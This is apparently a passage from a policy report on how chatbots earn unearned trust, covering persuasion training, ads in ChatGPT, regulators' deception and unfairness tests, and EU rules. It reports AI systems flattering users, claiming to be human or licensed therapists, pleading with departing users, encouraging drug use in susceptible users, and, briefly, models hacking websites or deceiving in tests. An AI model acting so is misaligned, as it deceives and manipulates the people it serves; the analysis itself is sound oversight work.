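A design can also be partly chosen and partly a by-product. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, testing 19 models on 707 political issues, and had trained some of the models to persuade. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Training models to persuade raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompt instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both seem to matter more than personalising the message or using a bigger model.

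The methods worked by getting the models to use more information in their arguments. But where they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. A company that trains a sales assistant this way could truthfully say that it never asked for false claims. But it chose to train for persuasion, and now that this result has been published, it can hardly say that the loss of accuracy was unforeseeable. The experiments concerned political views, so the size of the effect may differ when a model is selling goods or financial products.

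Newer studies mostly measure what finished models can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against random online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts. An assessor can use results like these, or scores on ImpactBench, to show that a product is persuasive or flattering, but she needs the company's records to learn how it came to be that way.

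### Advertising in chat assistants

Flattery can emerge from training without any bad motive, but companies also have commercial motives, and advertising became a bigger one in 2026. In October 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads, and Fortune (2026) pointed to the enormous cost of running the models. The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go tier. By the end of August, ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

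Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Copilot already carried ads before OpenAI introduced them. In spring 2026, EMARKETER's *AI chatbots turn to ads as costs mount* reported that Google was selling ads in its AI Mode search but denied any plans for them in the Gemini chatbot.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that the company labels ads and keeps them separate from the answers, and that it never sells users' data to advertisers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company picks ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. During the test, OpenAI was not to show ads near topics such as health or politics, or to users it believed to be under 18.

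An ad could influence an answer while the model is writing it, or much earlier, through training. Some public information is available about the first possibility. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a separate language model infers what the user wants from several turns of conversation and helps choose the ad. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), this process runs separately from the system that writes the replies. If so, the winning advertiser has no obvious way to influence the reply as it is written.

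Running ads and answers on separate systems doesn't rule out ads influencing answers through training. If a company chose between new models partly by how much ad revenue each brought in, it could end up with one that turns more conversations towards shopping, even if no ad directly affected a reply. This is only a possibility, and OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness. But users can't check, because they have no access to the training data or the fine-tuning, as the writer Alberto Romano argues in a passage that NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* cites.

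An assessor can test part of the promise from outside. Free users may opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, so she could put the same questions to accounts with and without ads and compare how often the answers recommend advertised brands. This would detect an influence that applies only when ads are on, but not a change in training that affected both sets of accounts. To detect that, she would need the reward specifications and, ideally, a model from before the ads began.

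In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". Steady trust doesn't show that the answers are independent of the ads, because users might not notice if they weren't. Most people who used the persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop noticed no bias.

The line between answers and ads may also become harder for users to see. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, introduces a test of Sponsored Agents, which are business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an ad. The whole conversation is advertising, and a promise about ChatGPT's own answers presumably doesn't cover it. An assessor should therefore test a sponsored agent as a separate product.

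### Anthropic's reasons for going without ads

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains why its chatbot, Claude, will stay free of ads. People tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, often about personal matters. If someone mentions sleeping badly, an assistant without ads can look for the cause, while one that depends on ads also has an incentive to sell them something. Anthropic adds that developers don't yet understand well how the goals they set shape a model's behaviour, so the effects of an advertising goal would be hard to predict.

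Anthropic objects even to ads that stay outside the answers, because they reward a company for keeping people in the app longer and bringing them back more often. It also thinks advertising incentives tend to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on ads. It concedes that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, and that other companies could reasonably decide differently. It may revisit its decision, and says it would explain why if it did.

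These are serious reasons, but Anthropic also had something to sell. Forrester describes how it built a Super Bowl advertising campaign on having no ads. Its claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" also goes too far. Going without ads removes one motive to hold people's attention, but a subscription business still needs people to renew, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people more willing to return. Some of the companion apps that plead with departing users make their money from subscriptions.

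### Rules on engagement, flattery and reliance

OpenAI and Anthropic have published similar-sounding positions on engagement. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic says that time spent and return visits aren't necessarily signs of helpfulness, and that the most useful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI's statement is easier to audit, because an assessor can compare it with product teams' targets. But it covers only time spent, so a team could aim for more visits, messages or thumbs-up ratings without breaking it. Thumbs-up ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

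OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic April 2025 update. The rule did little good because no launch test measured whether the model followed it. Anthropic's statement on ads addresses flattery only indirectly, by warning that models may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable users. It relies on the broader principle that Claude should be genuinely helpful, which comes from Claude's Constitution, the document that guides Claude's training. That principle implicitly covers flattery, but an auditor would need a measurable version of it.

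Both companies say less about reliance in these statements. OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the launch process. Anthropic wants Claude to help people keep thinking. Neither company says there how much reliance would be too much, so an assessor should ask what the company measures and what result would make it change the product.

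### Which records to request

Internal records are often most useful for their dates. Suppose a companion chatbot starts telling departing users that it has "one more thing" to say. If the line is in a product plan from March and the chatbot starts using it in April, somebody chose it. If it first appears after a training run that rewarded longer chats, and isn't in any earlier document, it is probably a by-product of that training, although somebody did choose to reward longer chats. Either way, once staff learn from an A/B test in June that the line keeps users from leaving, keeping it is a choice.

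In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, demanded records from Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) is a good template for an assessor's request. The order defines AI companions broadly enough to include general assistants that offer advice or emotional support.

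| Record | What it can reveal | What the FTC demanded |
|---|---|---|
| A/B tests | Whether the company knew that a cue kept people chatting, and whether it looked for harm | All research on harm or on how often and how long people chat, including A/B tests |
| Target metrics | What product teams were trying to raise | Plans to gain users or lengthen chats, and any link the company has drawn between engagement and revenue |
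| Reward specifications | Which behaviour training favoured | How the company trained and fine-tuned its models, with no mention of rewards |
| Launch reviews | What the company knew before release, and who approved it | Standards, metrics, thresholds, safeguards it rejected and why, and the approver's job title |
| Hidden instructions | Cues that someone wrote by hand | How the product uses such instructions, and those for the 25 most popular characters in each age group |
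| Staff concerns | Warnings that the tests missed | All documents about harms that employees or contractors raised |

A/B tests can be strong evidence, as they were in the FTC's case against the personal-finance company Credit Karma. The order also refers to features that are "designed to, or did or are likely to" lengthen chats, so a company can't leave out a feature just because it never planned the effect.

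A company's account of its training may be too vague about the reward specifications. The FTC asked for a detailed account of training, including material changes and the reasons for them, and a full answer ought to describe the rewards. But a company could reply only that it used reinforcement learning with user feedback, which would be true but nearly useless. In the business-plan example, the outcome depended on whether help had a weight of 30% or 25%. An assessor should ask for every reward signal by name, with its weight and the date and reason for each change. If the company used an automated judge to score responses, the assessor should also ask for the judge's instructions.

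She should also ask what the company did not test. A company that never measures flattery will have no document showing that it knew about any, so the absence of such documents may mean that the company didn't look. A dated list of everything the launch tests measured would show the gaps, and user complaints would show whether anyone had pointed them out.

If the records are unclear, the company can repeat the last stage of training without the suspect reward signal and see whether the behaviour goes away. That may be too expensive for its largest model, but repeating it on a smaller model trained in the same way would give some indication.

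### What has come of the FTC inquiry

The FTC has published no findings yet. It opened the inquiry under its power to study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose, and such studies usually take about five years. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June 2026 that the companies were cooperating, that data was already arriving and that he expected to publish the report sometime in 2027. He wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases, and planned to rely on the FTC's existing powers against deception and unfairness.

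Even then, the report may not help someone who has to judge a single product. The FTC will release confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so a named company's reward signals and launch reviews will probably remain confidential.

A separate investigation has moved faster. On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The agency requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and the subpoenas can lead to a lawsuit. They followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so the investigation may have little to do with flattery and engagement. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about how safe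 its chatbot was.

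## Legal tests that ask whether people were misled

A regulator who accuses a company of misleading people, as the attorneys general accused OpenAI, usually doesn't have to prove intent, so she often doesn't need records of how the company arrived at a design. She has to show what the product led people to believe, that the belief was false, and that it mattered to what they did. The United States and the European Union (EU) both have general rules of this sort that long predate chatbots.

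### The American test

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The agency defined "deceptive" in a policy statement of 1983, and the FTC (2016) repeated the definition in a later policy on advertisements that don't look like advertisements. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if

- it is likely to mislead consumers,
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
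- it is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide.

The first condition covers more than explicit false claims. According to the 1983 statement, anyone who sells a product for a purpose implies that it is fit for that purpose, and the FTC counts it as deception if it isn't. A company that sells a chatbot for checking symptoms could therefore deceive people without publishing an accuracy figure, if the chatbot is bad at checking symptoms. A company could also mislead people by omission, for example if its shopping assistant doesn't disclose which sellers pay for its recommendations.

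The second condition uses an imagined person, the reasonable consumer, as its standard. When a practice mainly affects or targets a particular group, the FTC judges it from that group's point of view. A companion app aimed at teenagers would be judged by how a reasonable 15-year-old would understand it. If a model singles out a few susceptible users, as the one in Williams and colleagues' study did, a regulator could argue that the practice mainly affected those users. But the regulator would first have to identify them, without a marketing plan that lists them as a target.

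The materiality requirement keeps the test from covering every inaccuracy. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, says that car buyers need to know the full price but not how the engine works. He adds that claims about privacy may be less likely to be material, because people often don't choose products by their privacy. An AI company could make the same argument about claims that it is independent of advertisers. Experiments can help settle this. Some readers in Salvi and colleagues' study gave up their e-book once they learned which ones were sponsored, so the information was material at least to them.

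### The European rule and the average consumer

The EU's main rule is in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. According to Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024), a misleading action or omission is unlawful if it causes the average consumer to take a "transactional decision", such as a purchase, that she would not otherwise have taken. Like the American rule, which requires materiality, the EU rule requires more than a false statement.

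In EU law, the average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". She is hypothetical, not a statistical average, and judges decide for themselves how she would react. Critics have long complained that she is more careful than most shoppers. In the Compass Banca case, an Italian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the concept needed updating.

*Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes a dispute between an Italian bank and the Italian competition authority. The bank gave customers who were signing for a loan a second contract, for insurance against risks unrelated to the loan. Customers could refuse the insurance, but the authority thought the presentation made the two contracts look like a single offer, especially to people who needed money quickly. It wanted the bank to wait seven days between the two signatures.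 The bank offered other changes, but the authority rejected them and fined it €4.7 million, and the bank went to court.

In November 2024, the Court of Justice kept the average consumer as the legal standard but accepted that, being only reasonably observant, this consumer can make decisions impaired by cognitive biases. The risk of a bias isn't enough to make a practice unfair; it must be "duly established" that the practice materially distorts the consumer's behaviour in the particular situation. Hinrichs and De Hert call this a cautious change with a high threshold, and expect national courts to apply it differently.

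The ruling makes controlled experiments on AI products more useful. A regulator who objects to a chatbot's sales talk needs evidence about that particular situation, not just research showing that people are suggestible. She could get it by randomly assigning ordinary customers to that chatbot or to a neutral version and finding that the first group buys far more of the sponsored products. She would still need to argue that the sales talk is unfair, because honest advice also changes what people buy.

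### Claims without words

A design can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true. Hinrichs and De Hert cite Teekanne, a case about a fruit tea whose box pictured raspberries and vanilla flowers, though the tea contained neither. The ingredient list was correct, but the Court held that a correct list may not be enough to undo the impression the pictures give. The FTC's policy on disguised advertisements rests on the same idea, since an ad laid out like a news article gives readers the impression that it is independent.

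AI products have many features that imply claims without stating them. A white coat on an avatar suggests medical training, and a row of links under an answer suggests that the linked pages support it. An assessor can ask a sample of users what they think a feature means and then check whether they are right. Each step needs its own evidence, and the following cases show how regulators have obtained it.

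### Credit Karma's "pre-approved" offers

Credit Karma recommends credit cards to its members. From February 2018 to April 2021, it told many of them that they were "pre-approved" for a card. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), alleges that the card companies had not approved anyone in advance. For many of the offers, the card companies turned down almost a third of applicants. Each application also triggered a credit check, which in many cases lowered the applicant's credit score.

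The FTC used Credit Karma's own A/B tests to show that the wording mattered. The company had compared "pre-approved" with a claim that the member's odds were "Excellent", and more people clicked on "pre-approved", though the public version of the complaint blacks out how many more. In internal documents, the company attributed the difference to the "certainty" the phrase conveyed.

The tests are evidence that the claim was material, but not that it was false. If the card companies had approved everyone, the tests would have shown only that people respond to good news. The refusals proved the claim false. Evidence that customers had misunderstood it came from the company's support staff. One of them told an angry customer, "If all you have is a good chance then we should call it that," and their training materials listed confusion about pre-approval as a common problem.

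Credit Karma had included disclaimers. One said that approval wasn't guaranteed but that 90% of pre-approved applicants got the card, a figure the FTC said was also false or unsupported. Another was in fine print more than 20 lines below the first "Apply now" link.

The settlement required Credit Karma to pay $3 million for its customers, stop making such claims and, according to the FTC (2022), preserve records of its user research, including A/B tests. The order became final in January 2023. No court tested the evidence, and the company told PYMNTS (*FTC Launches Claims Process for False Credit Karma ‘Preapprovals’*) that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations. It said it had dropped the statements years earlier and that members who shopped for cards on its site had an unusually high approval rate. That may be true, but a high rate falls short of the certainty the company had advertised.

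The case is easy to apply to a chatbot. Suppose a company finds that users follow advice more often when it begins "I've double-checked this", and keeps the phrase even though the model checks nothing. The A/B test would show that the phrase affects what people do, and the system's logs would show that the claim is false.

### X's blue checkmark

Twitter introduced its blue badge in 2009 to stop people from impersonating celebrities. To get one, users had to confirm their identity and show that they were notable. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the badge to anyone for $7.99 a month. Impostors posing as Donald Trump, LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly soon appeared, and the company paused sales after two days. It resumed them in December with some extra requirements, such as a confirmed phone number. In 2023 the company, by then called X,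 added an optional identity check.

The badge looked almost the same throughout, and users who clicked on it saw "This account is verified". The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) estimates from X's staffing that reviewers spent at most 53 to 79 seconds on the average application.

X had in effect carried out the test of earned trust that Jacovi and colleagues suggest when it made the badge a much less reliable sign of identity without changing its appearance. In a 2023 survey by Madelyne Xiao and colleagues, which the Commission cites, more than half of respondents still thought that the badge required proof of identity. Older people and those with weaker digital skills were modestly more likely to think so. That belief had been roughly correct for 13 years. People were now giving subscribers the trust that Twitter had earned by checking identities.

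The Commission brought the case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose Article 25 forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their choices. X's offence was falsely suggesting that it had verified users. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, notes that the DSA doesn't require platforms to verify anyone.

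Credit Karma had tested its claim, but X told the Commission that it had done no research or A/B testing on how users understood the badge. The lack of testing didn't protect X, because the Commission could use the outside survey and had evidence that X knew of the problem. Twitter employees had warned before the launch that the new badge could confuse people, and X acknowledged in its own risk assessment that some users might take it as proof of identity. X explained the new meaning accurately on a help page, but the page was three clicks away from the timeline where people saw the badge.

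X argued, among other things, that people generally knew what the badge now meant, that the survey was weak evidence, and that the old system had also made mistakes. The Commission rejected these arguments. The Journal reported that Republicans on a US House committee mocked the decision because one of its examples was a verified Donald Duck account. The Commission had conceded that users might not be fooled by such an account, but it was more worried about foreign governments posing as ordinary citizens.

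The €120 million fine was the first under the DSA, and €45 million of it was for the checkmark. The rest concerned X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. X announced its appeal to the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *Musk’s X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026). EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) records a separate action by X's parent company. In September the US Justice Department applied to join the case on X's side, and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). A judgment could still change how useful the decision is as a precedent.

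Article 25 covers only online platforms, so it may not apply to a chatbot that talks to each user privately, but the method of proof is still useful. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, points out that researchers could in principle have reproduced most of the findings without access to confidential documents. An assessor can likewise record what a badge or label on an AI product looks like, find out what the company does before awarding it, and survey users about what they think it means.

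### Accuracy claims and missing warnings

The simplest AI cases concern numerical claims. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, which Mufarrige describes, the company said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia, but had trained the model to classify only academic writing. In the company's internal tests on other kinds of text, the tool was right 53.2% of the time, barely better than chance. A teacher who believed the advertisement and used the tool on a pupil's blog post could have wrongly accused the pupil of using AI. Workado settled in 2025 and agreed not to make accuracy claims without evidence to support them.

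The FTC also sued Air AI in August 2025. The company had told small businesses that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service staff, and the FTC alleges that buyers failed to earn the promised profits or even recover what they had paid. Both cases concern companies' advertising claims about their products, not how the AI behaved in conversation.

Italy's competition authority came closer to that in the case of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users clearly enough that the chatbot could produce false or invented information. Under this theory of omission, a fluent answer with no warning lets people assume it is reliable, and they might use the service differently if they knew how often it made things up. The authority closed the case by January 2026, without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek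 made binding commitments to give clearer and more prominent warnings.

This outcome came quickly, but it set a low standard. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it can't help a user tell good answers from bad ones. The authority also didn't have to decide how often a chatbot can be wrong before failing to warn users about its errors becomes misleading.

### Replika and chatbots that pose as professionals

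In January 2025, three advocacy groups, Encode, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Young People's Alliance, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that its advertisements misrepresented scientific studies, made unsupported claims about health benefits and used testimonials from people who didn't exist. They also said the companion's design encouraged users to become emotionally dependent on it.

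The two halves of the complaint would need different evidence. An investigator can check a testimonial by looking for the person who gave it. The second half concerns emotional dependence, which is not a false belief, so it fits better under the FTC's separate power over unfair practices, which concerns harm. The FTC doesn't have to act on complaints from outside groups. That September it ordered seven companies to provide information about companions, but Replika's maker, Luka, was not one of them.

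States have their own consumer-protection laws. In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, a service for making chatbots. His office said that chatbots had posed as licensed mental-health professionals, made up qualifications and claimed that conversations were confidential. An investigation doesn't prove these allegations, but they would be strong deception claims. No chatbot has a therapist's licence, so a chatbot's claim to have one is false, and people have good reason to care whether the adviser they confide in is licensed. A company might answer that its users wrote the characters, or that everyone knows they are fictional. A survey like the one in the X case could test whether users do know this.

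### The duty to disclose an AI

The EU has removed the need for such arguments about whether people knew they were talking to an AI. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI from the first interaction at the latest. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed some of the Act's other obligations.

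Disclosure isn't required where the fact would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", the same standard used for the average consumer. Otherwise, a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone was fooled or decided differently as a result. Whether the disclosure changes how much people trust the system is a separate question.

Three months after the duty began, companion chatbots told Phillips they were human. If their makers serve people in the EU, a notice at sign-up may not be enough to meet the duty. It seems hard to argue that a product properly informs its users if it later claims to be human.

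### The FTC's approach in 2026

In his March 2026 speech, Mufarrige argued that cases against deception help the AI industry, because people will adopt a new technology more readily if they can believe what sellers tell them about it. He cited the Workado and Air AI cases as examples. He was giving his own views, not necessarily the agency's.

He contrasted them with the case of Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews. The FTC had obtained an order against Rytr in 2024 on the theories that it gave others the means to deceive people and that generating reviews without regard for their accuracy was unfair. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside. It said the original complaint had ignored the service's benefits and hadn't alleged that Rytr knew its customers would break the law. Mufarrige said condemning a technology because someone might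 misuse it was inconsistent with the law.

On companion chatbots, he promised only a study that would weigh possible harm against innovation. The October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which cover marketing as well as security, don't clearly depart from this approach. A company that exaggerates its AI's accuracy therefore still has reason to worry about the FTC, and probably much more reason than one whose chatbot is merely ingratiating.

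### What the tests miss

The table applies the deception tests to features from earlier experiments and audits. No court has ruled on most of these features, so the last column is an estimate of how a case would probably go.

| Feature | Claim that a regulator could identify | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| A companion says that it is human | A person is writing to you | Deceptive, unless it is plainly fiction |
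| An answer cites an invented source | This source exists and supports the answer | Deceptive, if it affects what people do |
| "I'm being totally objective" | The praise is an impartial assessment | Arguably deceptive, but hard to tie to a decision |
| "One more thing" when the user says goodbye | There is something else to tell you | Allowed, if the chatbot then says something |
| The chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel | None, only an opinion | Allowed |
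| A warm and attentive manner | None that anyone could check | Allowed |

The tests work well for the features at the top of the table, which are false signs of trustworthiness. Products at the bottom can gain unearned trust without saying anything untrue. For example, a regulator would struggle to point to a false statement by the flattering model in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In Europe, the regulator would also have to identify a transactional decision, which doesn't include deciding whether to apologise to your brother.

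There is a good case for stopping there. Officials can compare a claim of 98.3% accuracy with a test result, but nobody knows the correct amount of friendliness. People also want different things, and some do better with encouragement than with bluntness. If officials regulated tone, they would be choosing a personality for everyone, and companies would have to guess which personality was legal. Users who dislike a gushing assistant can switch to a drier one. The evidence would also support leaving warmth alone, because warmth has had little effect on trust in experiments so far.

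But tone can be left to taste only if users can tell what they are getting. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's jokes knows that it makes jokes. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who called the flattering model "objective" thought they were getting candour, so they weren't choosing flattery over it. A regulator could still act if the company had advertised an honest assistant while knowing that it flattered people. But a cautious company would not advertise honesty, and would lose little, since users infer honesty from the conversation anyway.

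Credit Karma could have avoided most of its trouble in a similar way. It might have dropped the word "pre-approved" and had a friendly chatbot ask members a few questions about their plans, then tell them that a particular card sounded right for them. The banks might have turned down just as many applicants, but the FTC would have had no false promise to cite in its complaint.

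## Legal tests that ask whether choice was distorted or harm done

A chatbot that tells people a credit card sounds right for them has promised nothing, so a regulator would need another ground for objecting, such as that it distorted people's choices or left them worse off. American law has a general test for harm, while the EU mostly tests for distortion, under several acts that use different terms. Goodwin's *Background* (2025) lists "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate", "subvert" and "materially distort" among the words these acts use for dark patterns, and warns that authorities could pursue the same design under two sets of rules.

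### The American test for unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. Under a definition that Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair only if

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
- consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury themselves, and
- benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

A company can act unfairly without anyone believing anything false. For example, charging people's cards without permission is unfair even if the company never communicates with them.

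Substantial injury usually means lost money. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that emotional impact would not ordinarily be enough, but a small harm to many people could be. Time can count too. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a case about a website that fraudsters used to draw cheques on other people's bank accounts, a federal appeals court took into account the time and trouble it took victims to get their money back.

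Whether people could avoid an injury depends on what they knew and what they could do about it. The maker of a companion chatbot will say that anyone can close the app. That is a fair answer to an open plea such as "Don't abandon me", which users can recognize as pressure to stay. It is a weaker answer for flattery, because people can't avoid something they take for courtesy, and half of the people Shi and colleagues interviewed saw nothing wrong with flattery.

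Under the last condition, the regulator must count what users gain. The warmer models in Kirk and colleagues' month-long study brought only modest benefits, but the measured harms were also modest. On present evidence, a case against a companion's warm manner would probably fail at the first condition. A case against a companion that kept billing people who had tried to cancel would be much stronger.

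### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC brought that kind of case against Amazon in June 2023, alleging that the company signed people up for Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and then made it hard to cancel. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. According to the complaint, it took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

Only one of the four claims alleged unfairness, for charging people without their informed consent. The other three were brought under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). For subscriptions that renew automatically, ROSCA requires an online seller to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

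The FTC's evidence came from the screens and from Amazon's internal documents. One employee had called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The complaint also alleged that executives had slowed, avoided and undone changes that would have reduced unwanted sign-ups, because the changes would have cost Amazon money. As in the Credit Karma case, the evidence was that the company had kept a less clear design after comparing it with a clearer one.

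Judge John Chun relied on simpler evidence when he ruled on 17 September 2025, before the trial, that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. The FTC had to show only the order in which things appeared on the screen. The trial opened the following week, and within days Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. As a result, no jury decided whether the design was unfair or said which internal documents it found convincing.

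ROSCA also explains much of the settlement's size. A billion dollars of it was a civil penalty, which the FTC can seek under ROSCA but generally can't seek for a first violation of Section 5 alone. The other $1.5 billion was for refunds, and in 2021 the Supreme Court had ruled out the FTC's usual way of getting refunds in cases that rest only on Section 5. A chatbot company that lost a case based only on unfairness might therefore face little more than an order to stop the practice.

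Paying refunds required working out which members would not have joined if the screens had been clear. The settlement used low usage as a proxy, on the theory that people who hardly use a membership probably didn't want it. Automatic payments of up to $51 went to people who had signed up through the disputed screens and had used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. Others could file a claim. The same proxy would fail for a companion chatbot, because people who can't stop using it look the same in the usage data as very satisfied customers.

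ROSCA applies quite directly to one chatbot design. If a user can cancel her subscription only by telling the chatbot, and the chatbot pleads with her or changes the subject, the company will struggle to call that a simple way to stop the charges. ROSCA does not protect users of the free version, however long the chatbot keeps them talking.

### Does the DSA's ban cover ChatGPT?

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission fined X for its checkmark, prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or "otherwise materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. It requires neither a payment nor an injury, and it doesn't mention intent. The Commission relied on the part about deception in the X case, but the rest of the prohibition could cover a design that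 contains no false statement, such as a refusal button that takes six clicks to find.

The DSA's ban on manipulative interface design doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data-protection law already covers, which excludes much of what a company does to its own customers. The ban also applies only to online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store information at a user's request and disseminate it to the public.

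On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" and Reddit and Roblox very large online platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The search engine status is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 25 applies to ChatGPT only if it also counts as a platform. Platforms disseminate information to the public, and a private conversation is hard to describe that way. A feature that publishes users' work, such as a public directory of custom chatbots, might qualify as a platform by itself, but the ban would still not cover users' private chats.

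Even the scope of the designation is unsettled. It is based on a figure of 159.1 million users, which Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function. Many conversations involve no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". The decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may at least count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess alongside those of search.

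For someone assessing trust cues, that duty to assess risks is the main thing the designation adds. By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing systemic risks, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being. The DSA's recitals mention interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions as one source of such risks. So the Commission could ask OpenAI what it has done about a chatbot that people find hard to leave, even though the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces probably doesn't apply. OpenAI must also submit to independent audits, account for its advertising system and publish a repository of its ads.

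### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act does cover private conversations, but its bar is much higher. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system if

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
- their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision,
- people therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and
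- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, a list that doesn't include loneliness. It doesn't require a particular technique, but it again applies only where the distortion of behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

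Although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent to manipulate, the Commission said in its February 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the courts, that a system can fall under the ban even if neither its developer nor the company using it intended any manipulation. For instance, the system may have picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because they were rated highly during training. That describes the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments, which learned to encourage drug use in the few simulated users who rewarded it.

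The Commission's guidelines also allow lawful persuasion, in which the persuader is open about what it is doing, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it for themselves. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, so a warm tone alone doesn't make it unlawful. More than half of the people who used the labelled version of Salvi and colleagues' bookshop chatbot chose a sponsored book, but that version would probably still be allowed if what it said about the books was true. The unlabelled version looks worse but would almost certainly be allowed too, because an unwanted e-book isn't significant harm.

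The harm requirement keeps most engagement design outside the ban. Under the Commission's guidelines, harm can be psychological. One of their examples is a companion app whose humanlike and emotional cues lead to addiction-like use and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. Adding "one more thing" at the end of a chat is far less harmful.

In May 2026 the European Commission published its first review of the prohibitions, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Several respondents to its consultation had asked about dark patterns and addictive design. The Commission answered that Article 5 already covered the most harmful instances and that consumer law or the DSA might cover others. It gave much the same answer about AI companions and mental-support chatbots, which it will monitor. Because the rules for enforcing the ban were not due to apply until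 2 August 2026, the Commission had no cases to draw on and based its view that the law is adequate on the text.

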